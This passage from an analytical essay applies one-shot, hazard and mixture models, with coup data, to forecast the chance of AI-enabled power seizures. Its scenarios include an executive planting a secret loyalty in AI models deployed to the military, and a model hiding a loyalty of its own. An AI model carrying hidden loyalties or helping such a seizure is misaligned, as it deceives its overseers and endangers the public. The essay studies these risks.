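Many people distrust this method because it can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used this case to name the error in *The multiple stage fallacy*.

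*Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on the same argument, traces the error to three habits. First, people estimate later stages as though the earlier ones had not happened. A Trump who had won four stages would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was imagining in 2015, and people find it very hard to adjust for this enough in advance. Second, people treat stages as compulsory when they can be bypassed. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the last stage. Third, people avoid extreme probabilities, so every additional stage lowers the final estimate, even if that stage was never in serious doubt. Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether.

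Carlsmith accepts much of this but still defends multiplying, because some outcomes need many things to go a certain way, and a forecaster who guesses the conclusion directly, or reduces the argument to one or two premises, can easily overlook that. He agrees that his steps leave out some routes, which makes his product a lower bound. As a check, he redid the calculation with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

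The superforecasters' answers are a better test of whether long chains bias estimates downward. Their median answers for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but when asked directly for the chance that all six were true, they gave a median answer of 1%. The gap is consistent with such a bias but doesn't prove it. The median for each premise can come from a different person, so the product may not match anyone's view. The gap also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth.

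The objection has less force against a short chain. If a forecaster's probability for every step is two-thirds of what it should be, the product is about eleven times too low over six steps. Over Davidson's two doubtful steps it is 2.25 times too low, so a true 22.5% would appear as 10%. That error is still serious, but it is probably within the uncertainty he would admit to anyway. Splitting "the plan works" into ten technical hurdles to refine his estimate would probably lower it, and the lower figure would be suspect.

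### When the same facts drive attempt and success

The chance of an attempt can be multiplied by the chance of success even if the two are not independent, as long as the chance of success is estimated for the attempts people would actually make. Errors arise when someone instead estimates it separately for a typical attempt.

Suppose safeguards are weak in half of possible futures and strong in the other half. The chance of an attempt and the chance that an attempt succeeds are both 70% where safeguards are weak and 10% where they are strong. Both chances average 40%, and multiplying those averages gives 16%. The actual chance of a successful seizure is 25%, which is half of 49% plus half of 1%. It is higher because most attempts occur where safeguards are weak, so 62.5% of attempts succeed. If Davidson's 40% chance of success was an average over all futures, not only those in which an executive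 makes an attempt, applying the correction from this example would raise his 10% estimate to about 16%.

People are more likely to try when they expect to win, and there are other good reasons to expect such a link. One is alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend. Filan suggested that an executive who trains a secret loyalty into a model should worry that the model is hiding a loyalty of its own. Even a one-in-twenty chance of this might deter somebody who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced at first, because companies may accept that sort of risk whenever they release a model. He then granted that a plotter would want to push the AI into the armed forces faster than rival companies did, so a company worried about alignment would have another reason to hold back.

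Better alignment would therefore make attempts both more common and more likely to succeed. An estimate that uses a single chance of attempt and a single chance of success, regardless of how alignment turns out, will miss the futures where both are high.

The link could also be negative. A president who faces prison after leaving office might make an attempt despite poor odds, and if most attempts came from people that desperate, the success rate among attempts would be below average. The recorded coups in the previous section suggest that plotters usually wait for better odds, but most of those plotters were soldiers, unlike the people in Davidson's scenarios.

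### After a failed attempt

The one-shot model ends with the first attempt, whether or not it succeeds. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland raises a related objection to Carlsmith's steps, which focus on whether the world avoids a catastrophe. He suggests it would be better to consider whether the world reaches a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Defeating a coup may not bring the world any closer to that state.

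Some past failures were final, while others were later reversed. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of a Russian mercenary force, began a march on Moscow in 2023, gave up, and died in a plane crash two months later. In Venezuela, by Davidson's account, opponents jailed the head of state for a while, but he got out, won re-election and became an autocrat. A forecaster who recorded the outcome when he was jailed would have counted it as a failure.

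A failed attempt may also prompt people to add the safeguards that were missing. Carlsmith describes how accidents with misaligned AI could lead companies to recall products, governments to pass laws and sign agreements, and markets to shift. Discovering a secretly loyal model might have the same effect. He adds that very fast progress would leave less time for such corrections. A second group of plotters who had learned from the first would also leave less time.

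In the reconstruction of Davidson's estimate, an opportunity has a 40% chance of leading to an attempt, and 60% of attempts fail, so 24% of opportunities end in a failed attempt. If a failed attempt were followed by one more opportunity with the same odds, the total would rise from 10% to 12.4%. If every failed attempt were followed by another opportunity, without limit, the total would still rise only to 13.2%.

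The increase is small because the executive in this example makes no attempt in 60% of opportunities. The one-shot model counts these cases as safe from then on. But if the executive can change their mind the following year, or a less scrupulous successor takes over the company, the opportunity is still there, and the total risk depends on how long it lasts.

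## The hazard model: risk that accumulates with time

The hazard model allows for repeated opportunities by replacing the single chance of an attempt with a rate, summed over the time the window stays open.

### From a rate to a probability

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that no seizure has happened by time t. It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. The hazard at that time is h(t). If no seizure has happened yet, the chance of one in the next very short interval, dt, is h(t) × dt. To reach the end of that interval safely, a state has to survive up to the start of it and then survive the interval itself:

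S(t + dt) = S(t) × [1 − h(t) × dt]

Survival therefore falls at a rate of h(t) × S(t), and the only function that starts at 1 and falls this way is

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

Here e is a constant of about 2.718, and H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up from the opening of the window until time t. A seizure either has happened by then or has not, so its probability is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard is constant, H is the rate multiplied by the time. A hazard of 2% a year over five years gives an H of 0.1 and a probability of 9.5%. H is not a probability, so it can exceed 1. Over a hundred years at the same rate, H reaches 2 and the probability is 86%.

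The formula depends only on the total, so one year at 10% adds as much risk as fifty years at 0.2%.

A constant hazard is also memoryless, so a state that has survived ten years of it is no safer in the eleventh year than it was in the first. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same mathematics to AI systems that fail at long tasks, and compares it to radioactive decay, where an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted.

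### Counting in years

Records of coups usually come by country and year, so it is often easier to work with a yearly probability, p. If p is the same every year, the chance of getting through n years without a seizure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the constant-hazard model with time divided into discrete periods. When the hazard is small, it is almost equal to the yearly probability. For example, a hazard of 2% a year gives a yearly probability of 1.98%.

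Many people skip the formula and multiply the yearly probability by the number of years. The table shows when this works.

| Yearly probability | Years | n × p | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 5 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 30 | 60% | 45% |
| 10% | 5 | 50% | 41% |
| 10% | 30 | 300% | 96% |

Multiplying n by p overestimates the total risk for the same reason that adding the probabilities of independent routes does. As long as n × p is below about 10%, the error is at most about a twentieth of the result, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty in p.

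### How often coups happen

Many researchers take their coup rates from the dataset that Powell and Clayton Thyne present in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 possible events and checked the doubtful ones against press reports. This left 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

These numbers depend on what counts as a coup. Powell and Thyne use the definition already described, and also require an attempt to be illegal and overt. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The group that removed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 held power for three days, so its attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne exclude popular uprisings and foreign invasions. They also exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

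Powell and Thyne also excluded 52 cases as executive coups, or self-coups. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) found 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, counting only rapid, illegal ones. Neither dataset includes leaders who remove checks on their power slowly over a decade.

Another large registry, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, lists 472 realised coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is 54% if conspiracies are excluded and 41% if they count as failed attempts. Timoneda cites a third dataset, Colpus, in which about half of all attempts since 1946 failed. A success rate near one-half is therefore fairly robust for overt attempts, but not for broader definitions of a coup.

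We can turn the counts into rates by dividing them by the number of country-years, where one country-year is one country over one year. Independent states accumulated roughly 9,000 country-years between 1950 and 2010, so Powell and Thyne's counts give about 5 attempts and 2.5 successes per hundred country-years.

The rate has since fallen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 attempts since 1950. If that count is right, the years after 2010 added only a few dozen, a little over one attempt per hundred country-years. The count may soon change. On 29 August 2026 Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt made in Niger that day, and warned that larger updates in the following weeks would bring "substantial revisions".

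### Rich, long-lived democracies

A world average is a poor guide to the risk in the United States. Nearly three-quarters of the attempts in Colpus were in dictatorships, and Powell and Thyne found only 12 attempts in Europe in 61 years, four of them successful.

Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimated each democracy's hazard of breakdown from its income, economic growth, political history and neighbours. A breakdown here means that the country falls below an index's threshold for democracy. This differs from a coup, but it usefully includes takeovers by elected leaders. For the United States, the estimated yearly risk was 0.04% on the Polity index, 0.07% on the V-Dem index and 0.6% for losing Freedom House's "free" rating. On a fourth index, which records only whether a country meets certain electoral standards, it was 0.00002%.

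The highest of these four figures is 30,000 times the lowest, although all four describe the same country at about the same time. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, but the general picture is clear enough. The Polity figure is about one-sixtieth of the worldwide rate of successful coups from 1950 to 2010.

Ward and Beger's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (2017) gave the United States a much higher chance of a coup attempt that year, 2%, ranking it 103rd of 161 countries. They explained that their model includes infant mortality, which is higher in the United States than in other developed countries. They also thought their forecasts were too high in general, because the model had learned mostly from decades when coups were more common. Neither problem has much to do with whether American generals would attempt a coup, so Treisman's estimates are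 a more credible baseline.

Very low estimates are also problematic because they rest on events that have hardly ever happened. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a 2020 blog post, counts 1,076 combined years in democracies more than 50 years old, with no collapse into dictatorship. If every year is an independent test, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly risk still runs from zero to 0.34%.

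But the years are not independent tests. The same president usually governs for at least four of them, and one recession can hit many countries at once. The post uses a rule of thumb for events that have never happened, which sets the probability at 1/(n + 2) after n tests. With 1,076 tests, the risk is 0.1% a year. With only 25, one for each old democracy in the data, it is 3.7%. The author considers both extreme and settles on a range of 0.2% to 1%. That range is a judgement, but it is easier to defend than an estimate the post criticises, in which the political scientist Adam Przeworski put the chance that an American election result would not be respected at 1 in 1.8 million.

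### Attempts and successes within the hazard

A hazard can be split in the same way as a one-shot probability:

hazard of a successful coup = rate of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

For the world between 1950 and 2010, this is 5% × 0.5, or 2.5% a year. Ward and Beger made the same split in their forecasts. They gave Turkey a 4% chance of a successful coup and a 6% chance of a failed one in 2017, so the chance of an attempt was 10%, and an attempt had a 40% chance of success. Disposition and ability therefore matter in both models, and the hazard model adds only how often attempts occur.

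The split also shows that AI can raise the hazard only so far by making attempts more likely to succeed. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so if half of all attempts already succeed, a higher success rate can at most double the hazard. In general, the maximum multiplier is one divided by the current success rate. Ward and Beger put the odds at two to one that an attempt in Russia would fail, so the maximum there is three. If AI is to multiply the hazard by ten from a starting success rate of one-half, attempts must also become at least five times as common.

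Ability still matters, because it also affects the number of attempts. Suppose that in one year a hundred groups would like to seize power. Four of them have even odds of success and the rest have no chance, so four try and two succeed. AI then gives 36 of the others even odds too, so forty try and twenty succeed. The success rate is still 50%, but the hazard has risen tenfold without any group becoming more ambitious. Because plotters choose when to act (the selection effect again), an improvement in ability can show up almost entirely as extra attempts.

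The ceiling applies only to routes with a past success rate. Multiplying the past rate doesn't help for a seizure by the head of an AI company, because that rate is almost zero and ten times it is still almost zero. A forecaster has to estimate the hazard of that route separately and add it to the hazard of the older routes.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a rich, old democracy has a baseline hazard of 0.2% a year, AI raises it tenfold, and the window lasts five years. These numbers are illustrative. The baseline is at the bottom of the range in the Skeptonomics post and between Treisman's Polity and Freedom House figures. The tenfold increase and the five-year window are invented.

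The hazard in the five-year window is 2% a year, so the cumulative hazard is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 and the probability of a seizure is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. Without AI, the risk over the same five years would be 1%. The 9.5% figure is close to Davidson's 10% only because of the numbers chosen.

If the risk of a successful seizure starts at 0.2% a year and half of attempts succeed, the chance of an attempt is 0.4% a year. The risk could reach 2% if every attempt succeeded and attempts became five times as common, at 2% a year. If the success rate stays at one-half, attempts have to become ten times as common, at 4% a year. A sceptic can then ask why we should expect that many attempts, which is a more concrete question than whether the risk is ten times higher.

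The estimated risk is about as uncertain as the baseline. The same tenfold increase gives a five-year risk of 2% with Treisman's Polity figure of 0.04%, and 26% with the Freedom House figure of 0.6%. The multiplier is even less certain, because there are no past cases to estimate it from.

### A hazard that rises with capability

The calculation assumed that the hazard jumps to its new level when the window opens and then stays there. AI capabilities are more likely to keep improving, which would keep raising the hazard unless safeguards improved as well. The formula P = 1 − e^(−H) doesn't require a constant rate. We only have to add up the hazard as it changes:

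h(t) = h₀ × m(t)

Here h₀ is the baseline hazard and m(t) is the multiplier at time t. Suppose the multiplier grows at a steady percentage rate, from 1 to 10 over five years. The cumulative hazard is then 0.039 and the probability is 3.8%, compared with 9.5% if the hazard is ten times the baseline from the first day. The fifth year contributes about two-fifths of the cumulative hazard. If growth continues at the same rate for five more years, the multiplier reaches 100 and the risk over the whole decade is 35%, compared with 18% for a constant tenfold hazard.

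A forecaster who assumes a constant rate can therefore underestimate the later risk by averaging over the low-risk early years, or overestimate the early risk by using the rate from the end of the window. The hazard may also change abruptly. It could jump when an army puts its first large robot force into service, or drop when a law places several people in command of that force.

Political scientists already work with hazards that vary. Treisman's models let the hazard rise or fall as a democracy gets older, and each feature of a country multiplies it. On the Polity index, an extra percentage point of economic growth multiplies the hazard of breakdown by 0.92, and doubling a country's income multiplies it by about 0.65. AI capability could enter such a model as another feature, with a multiplier above one. But researchers lack a set of countries that differ in how much AI could help someone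 take power, with enough seizures among them to measure the effect.

A hazard can also seem to fall when nothing has become safer. Ord points out that a mixture of cases with different constant hazards has an overall hazard that declines over time, because high-risk cases tend to fail first. Suppose half the countries in a group have a 4% annual hazard of a coup and the other half 0.4%. The average hazard starts at 2.2%. After thirty years, it is 1.3% among countries that have not yet had a coup, even though no country's own hazard has changed. A long quiet period in the world as a whole is therefore weak evidence that the danger in any particular country has passed.

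### Countries and years that are not alike

If every country had faced the same 5% yearly rate of coup attempts since 1950, only about one in eight would have reached 2010 without one, even allowing for the states that became independent late in the period. Powell and Thyne recorded attempts in just 94 states, so about half the world's countries had none, while Bolivia alone had 23. Almost no country, then, had a rate close to the 5% average.

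Some of this comes from lasting differences between countries, and some from coups making further coups more likely. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that coups tend to "beget more coups", and Powell's finding that attempts are much more likely in the year after a coup fits that pattern. Events can also spread across borders. UChicago News reports that political scientist Susan Stokes and colleagues found signs of contagion among leaders eroding their own democracies.

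When coups cluster, an average rate overstates the chance that a given country has at least one. Five attempts per hundred country-years could mean five countries with one attempt each, or one country with five. For AI-enabled power seizure, the chance of a first success matters far more than the number of attempts, since one success may prevent any later seizures. But a first success could also lead to more through imitation. If others saw a president seize power with a loyal robot army, the hazard in their countries would rise just afterwards.

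Quiet years can also depend on each other. An executive who refuses on principle this year will probably refuse next year, but multiplying the same (1 − p) year after year treats each refusal as independent. Split-population models allow for this dependence by assuming that some cases can never have the event.

### Whether the past process still operates

A historical rate is useful only if the process that produced it continues, and the process behind coups has already changed more than once. Ward and Beger report that attempts fell from an average of five to ten a year in earlier decades to between two and four after 2001. They suspect that the internet contributed, because governments can now reach the public directly and plotters find it harder to persuade everyone that they have already won. The trend then reversed in Africa, where Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn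 to Military Coups*, count eleven coups between 2020 and 2025. Across the continent's 54 countries, that is more than 3 per hundred country-years, above the world's average rate of successful coups in 1950–2010.

In Treisman's data, takeovers by incumbents have replaced military coups as the main way democracies end, mostly because coups became much rarer. Among countries that lost Freedom House's "free" rating after 1972, incumbents were responsible for 76% of cases and coups for 23%.

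This matters because the features that protect a country from one method may not protect it from the other. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article on the research behind Rau and Stokes's *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (2024), notes that older democracies were virtually immune to military coups in the twentieth century but have had little protection from the recent wave of erosion. Treisman finds that long experience of democracy may protect against both, though the effect is often not statistically significant. These findings are partly compatible, since a democracy can erode for years without crossing Treisman's threshold for breakdown. The erosion record is probably the closer comparison for an executive coup with AI, and it is much less reassuring.

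Treisman also tested the method by estimating a simple model from data up to 1999, using only income and state capacity, and comparing its forecasts with what happened between 2000 and 2018. The model predicted 22 breakdowns on the Polity index, which matched the actual number, but only 19 on V-Dem's index, where there were 40. Adding economic growth and each country's democratic history raised the V-Dem forecast to 46. The method can work well when technology doesn't change dramatically, but even then its accuracy can depend on the index and variables used.

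The income above which democracies seem safe has also risen. In an earlier article for Good Authority, Treisman wrote that no democracy had failed with an income above $22,000 per person. By 2021 he put the limit at about $26,000, Hungary's income when two of the indices downgraded it in 2018. Polity even coded the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020, two years after the data behind Treisman's estimate of 0.04% end. He considers that coding inconsistent with Polity's own rules, but allows that a very rare event might have happened.

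AI could stop wealth from protecting democracies without changing anything these models measure. One explanation Treisman gives for why rich democracies survive is that educated, well-connected citizens can watch their leaders and resist a power grab. If a leader no longer needs those citizens as soldiers, officials or workers, their resistance would be much less effective. The country would be as rich and as long-established as before, so its estimated hazard would stay low.

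## How far the two models' estimates diverge

A split-population model allows some countries to face no risk, whereas the constant-hazard model assumes that all of them are exposed. A president with a fully obedient robot army might never want to use it against the courts, or an executive might face safeguards that no plan could beat. In either case, unless the situation changes, a seizure is no more likely within twenty years than within one.

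### One formula for both models

P(T) = π(1 − e^(−λT))

Here π is the probability that the situation allows a seizure at all, λ is the yearly hazard if it does, and T is the length of the window in years. The part in brackets is the hazard model's probability from the previous section.

If π is 1, P(T) equals the term in brackets, which is the pure hazard model. The one-shot model is the opposite extreme, where λT is large. The term in brackets is 95% when λT is 3 and 99.995% when λT is 10. P(T) is then practically equal to π, and a longer window adds almost nothing.

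In the one-shot case, where π is the final answer, "allows" has to cover both the chance that somebody attempts a seizure and the chance that the attempt works. In the general formula, λ can account for part of that, because a willing leader may still wait years for the right moment. So two forecasters who put π at 16% and 32% don't necessarily disagree about anyone's scruples or safeguards.

Over a short window, π and λ are almost impossible to tell apart. A 10% chance of facing a 10% yearly hazard gives a first-year risk of about 1%, the same as facing a 1% yearly hazard for certain. After fifty years, the cumulative risk has levelled off at 10% in the first case and reached 39% in the second.

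### Countries at risk and countries that are immune

Political scientists use models of this kind to study how governments fall. Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, distinguished democracies that survive because they have consolidated from those that survive only because of favourable circumstances. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, used the same distinction to make forecasts for the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force. They define an irregular leadership change as a leader gaining or losing office in breach of the country's rules, whether through a coup, a revolt, mass protests or an assassination. Their data cover up to 168 countries and contain 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014.

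The method has two equations. One estimates the chance that a country is at risk at all, from features that differ mainly between countries and change slowly, such as income or the severity of state repression. The other estimates the timing, from things that change month by month, such as protests and inflation. Beger and colleagues then multiply the two results:

conditional hazard = unconditional hazard × risk probability

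Mali had a coup in March 2012. Its estimate for February 2014 is the hazard 23 months after a coup, multiplied by the chance that a country like Mali is still at risk by then. That chance is close to zero for Sweden or Switzerland. For Thailand, it equaled 1 every month in one of the models, so Thailand's forecast changed only when the hazard did.

Their version is more flexible than the formula above. The hazard can rise or fall with the time since the last event, and a country can move in or out of the group at risk. Canada might be immune in one year and at risk the next if some disaster struck. (Anyone comparing the formulas should also know that a footnote in the 2014 report uses π for the immune share, the reverse of its meaning here.)

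Beger and colleagues combined seven such models, each based on a different explanation, though two of them received 97% of the weight. Their forecasts for April to September 2014 ranked Ukraine first, at 28%, and Thailand fifth, at 6%. Thailand's army staged a coup on 22 May. The models used data only up to March, but the forecast is less impressive than it looks because a court had already removed Thailand's prime minister by the time the report went out on 8 May. Beger and colleagues regarded that removal as an irregular change.

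Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), posted on the team's blog on the day of the coup, ranked Thailand fourth. A reader asked whether Thailand's forecast, evidently 9% in that version, meant a 91% chance that nothing would happen. Beger agreed, but replied that 9% was about 50 times the base rate. That comparison is wrong because the 0.17% base rate covers one month and the 9% forecast covers six. The base rate over six months is about 1%, so Thailand's forecast was about nine times the base rate, which is still informative.

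Beger's other point, that the ranking matters more than the probabilities, is better supported. In a test on later data, the combined model had an 84% chance of ranking a random month with an irregular change above a random month without one. But that tests the product of risk and hazard, not whether the method divided the two correctly, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the model based on public discontent, none of the variables meant to identify countries at risk was statistically significant. In the model with the largest weight, two of them, repression and acts of resistance, were significant.

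The structure of these models is worth borrowing for AI-enabled power seizure, but their numbers are not, for two reasons. First, the data mostly omit executive coups, because a president who shuts down the courts and stays in office has not caused a leadership change. Second, the method codes a country's spell without an irregular change as "at risk" if such a change ended it, and as "not at risk" if it was still going when the data stopped. Beger and colleagues admit that this rule will misclassify some countries, and for an event that has never happened, it would classify every country as immune.

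### The same 16% over different windows

We can see how much the choice of model matters by setting every version to the same probability of a seizure within five years. The table uses 16%, the product of the 40% probabilities that Davidson gave Filan for each of two steps. The mixture sets π at 32%, so that an exposed country has a one-half chance of a seizure within five years.

| Length of window | One-shot | Mixture, π = 32% | Constant hazard |
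|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 5 years | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 10 years | 16% | 24% | 29% |
| 20 years | 16% | 30% | 50% |

The last column uses a constant hazard of 3.5% a year. In the mixture, exposed countries face a hazard of 13.9% a year and the others face none.

We set the two models to agree at five years, and they stay close for windows of similar length. If the window lasts between four and seven years, the constant-hazard model gives between 13% and 22%. That range is no wider than the uncertainty in Davidson's own estimate, so a forecaster who is confident of a window of that length can mostly ignore the choice of model. Few people have grounds for such confidence, and the estimates diverge for much shorter or longer windows. At one year the one-shot estimate is nearly five times the constant-hazard estimate, and at twenty years it is less than a third of it.

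Over one year, the mixture gives nearly the same estimate as the constant hazard, because hardly any of the exposed countries have yet had a seizure. Over such a short window, only the product of π and λ matters. Over twenty years, the mixture has almost reached its ceiling of 32%. The twenty-year estimate would be 44% with π at 64%, and 20% with π at 20%, so for a long window the most valuable thing to know is π, the chance that the situation allows a seizure at all.

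### Fresh trials or the same trial

The estimates diverge because the constant-hazard model treats each year as a new trial with the same odds, while the one-shot model has a single trial whose result holds for all the years.

In reality, some conditions persist from year to year and others change. An executive's scruples, the design of the army's robots and the wording of the law can stay the same for a long time. But elections and boardroom coups bring in new people, and a crisis can change the mind of someone who has refused for years.

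We can estimate how much this matters by splitting the 16% into a 40% chance that the leader is willing and a 40% chance that safeguards are too weak, though this only loosely matches Davidson's two steps. Suppose a country gets a new leader every five years, and any willing leader who faces weak safeguards succeeds. If either all or none of the leaders are willing and the safeguards never change, the risk over twenty years is still 16%. If each new leader has a separate 40% chance of being willing but the safeguards stay the same, the risk is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or 35%. If the safeguards also have a new 40% chance of being too weak every five years, the risk is 50%, the same as under the constant hazard.

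The constant-hazard model gives the right estimate over twenty years if disposition and ability are both redrawn every five years, so it doesn't require anyone to reconsider a coup daily. Its estimate for the first year would still be wrong, because a willing leader who took office on the first day might act at once.

AI agents are a rare case where researchers can measure how independent repeated trials are. The research organisation METR gives an agent the same task several times. The runs would all succeed or all fail if the task alone determined the result, but the results would often be mixed if each run were independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) reports an earlier finding that all runs had the same result in 83% of METR's sets, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The runs are therefore only partly independent. Nobody can make this measurement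 for a state, because we can't return a country to the same starting conditions several times and count how often a coup occurs.

### What quiet years teach

Suppose five years pass with the window open and nobody seizes power. The constant-hazard model still gives a 16% risk over the next five years, while the one-shot model gives no risk if the opportunity has passed.

Suppose the mixture describes 100 countries, 32 of them exposed at the start, and half of the remaining exposed countries have a seizure in each five-year period. In the first five years 16 countries have a seizure, which leaves 84 without one, 16 of them still exposed. Eight of those 84, or 9.5%, have a seizure in the next five years. After ten years without a seizure, the chance of one in the next five is 5.3%, and after twenty it is 1.4%. As in the earlier mixture of high-risk and low-risk countries, the chance falls because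 we become more confident that our country was never exposed, even though no country has become safer.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) describes this as an evidential increase in robustness with no causal increase. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. A government that dismantled its safeguards because it had had twenty quiet years would be mistaking evidence of safety for a cause of it. If the safeguards were what made the country immune, removing them would leave it exposed again.

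The one-shot model's estimate of zero remaining risk applies only if the opportunity to seize power has already come, so a forecaster who isn't sure that it has can't use the model to conclude that the danger is over. Five years without a seizure can mean that the opportunity came and nobody took it, or that it hasn't come yet. If there was an even chance that it would come within those five years, and it carries a 16% risk whenever it comes, then the remaining risk after five uneventful years is 8.7%. This is close to the mixture's 9.5%, though the reasoning behind it is completely different.

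Quiet years are also weak evidence about which model is right. All three versions in the table put the chance of getting through the first five years at 84%, so five quiet years don't favour any of them. Ten quiet years have a probability of 84% under the one-shot model, 76% under the mixture and 71% under the constant hazard. Even twenty quiet years favour the one-shot model over the constant hazard by only 1.7 to one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would then be 63% confident in the one-shot model.

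The lesson also depends on the kind of seizure. In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), Svolik looked for a point after which a democracy's risk of breakdown is durably lower. He found that new democracies reach such a point for military coups, but not for takeovers by their own elected leaders. One possible explanation is that every new leader is partly a fresh trial, while an army that has learned to obey civilians tends to keep obeying them. Whatever the reason, a record without takeovers is less reassuring about elected leaders than about the military. It may be misleading if an AI model has a secret loyalty, because the model could be spreading through the armed forces in years that the forecaster has counted as uneventful.

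Rising capability can cancel the reassurance that quiet years provide. Suppose the mixture and its 16% risk over the first five years stay the same, but the hazard in exposed countries grows tenfold every five years. Five quiet years still lower the chance that a country is exposed from 32% to 19%. But nearly every exposed country will have a seizure in the next five years, so the risk for that period is 19%, higher than the original 16%. If every country were exposed and the risk over the first five years were still 16%, the risk over the next five would be 83%. Ord finds something similar for hazards of unknown size. Under his assumptions, survival remains encouraging when the underlying hazard grows as a power of time, even a high power, but not when it grows exponentially.

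### An uncertain hazard

The mixture is an extreme case of uncertainty about the hazard, since it allows only two values and one of them is zero. More ordinary uncertainty has the same effect. In the previous section, two of Treisman's indices put the yearly risk to American democracy at 0.04% and 0.6%. If AI multiplies whichever is right by ten, the hazard is 0.4% or 6%. If both are equally likely, the average is 3.2% a year.

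If the annual hazard is either 0.4% or 6%, the twenty-year risk is either 8% or 70%, and the average of those risks is 39%. A forecaster who instead puts the average hazard, 3.2%, into the formula gets 47%. The gap is much smaller over five years, when averaging the risks gives 14% and using the average hazard gives 15%.

Uncertainty about a fixed hazard always lowers the multi-year probability in this way. The chance of survival, e^(−λT), falls steeply at first as λ rises and then flattens out, which gives

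average of e^(−λT) ≥ e^(−(average λ) × T)

When the hazard is uncertain, using its average overstates the probability of a seizure, because a state can be lost to a first seizure only once. Raising an already high hazard adds little to that probability, since in most cases somebody would have seized power anyway. If the hazard is very low, the country probably survives, and a calculation that uses only the average gives this possibility too little weight.

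The Effective Altruism Forum post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* applies the point to headlines that take an expert estimate of around a 1% chance of nuclear war in the next year and compound it over a century to get an alarming total. With inputs the post considers realistic, compounding gives 76% over a hundred years, while a model in which the yearly estimate falls as peaceful years pass gives 57%. A comment under the post adds that the total can never exceed π, the probability that the world is vulnerable in the first place.

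Converting an estimate for a long period into annual figures also requires a correction, because uncertainty about the hazard makes the early years riskier than an even split suggests. In the table, the constant hazard and the mixture both reach 16% at five years, but the mixture begins at 4.4% a year and the constant hazard at 3.5%. Anyone deriving a figure for next year from Davidson's 10% "over the next 30 years" would need to allow for this.

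How quickly an estimate should fall depends on how much we already know. Ord points out that we learn almost nothing about human mortality from one more birthday, because we already have records of millions of deaths. We have no such records for states with loyal robot armies, so each year without a seizure should lower the estimate more. If the annual hazard is equally likely to be 0.4% or 6%, the average estimate falls from 3.2% to 1.8% after twenty years without a seizure.

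All this assumes that the hazard is unknown but the same every year. If each year's hazard were drawn independently, averaging the hazard before compounding it over the years would be correct.

An apparent decline in risk can therefore be real or come from a mixture, and a single survival curve may not show which. Research on AI agents has the same problem. The paper on half-lives described in the previous section found that a constant hazard fitted the agents' failures on long tasks well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, later concluded that the hazard probably falls as a task proceeds. Zhao then proved that the curves Ord relied on can't support this conclusion, because a mix of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curves. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, a standard fit still showed a steep decline.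 Repeated runs can separate the explanations, and for five frontier models they suggest a rising hazard, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. Researchers can't rerun a country's history as they can rerun software, so a few decades of it will not show whether the hazard is really falling.

### Which clock the hazard runs on

The one-year row of the table is the easiest to misuse. Someone who expects very fast AI progress might find it absurd to conclude from this row that the danger is small if the window lasts only a year. They would have a good argument, because a hazard model doesn't have to measure time in years.

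A hazard can accumulate over anything that brings new chances of the event. In Ord's work on half-lives, it accumulates over the time a human would need for the task, however quickly the AI agent finishes it. Risk can also depend on how many people are capable of causing the event. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models how long a civilisation lasts when a number of actors each have some chance of destroying it. In one example, a civilisation with a constant number of actors has even odds of surviving 600 years. If that number grows by 1% a year and each actor remains equally dangerous, the period falls to about 190 years because actor-years accumulate faster.

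For AI-enabled power seizure, the obvious alternative is a clock that counts AI progress. The formula keeps its shape:

P = π(1 − e^(−μN))

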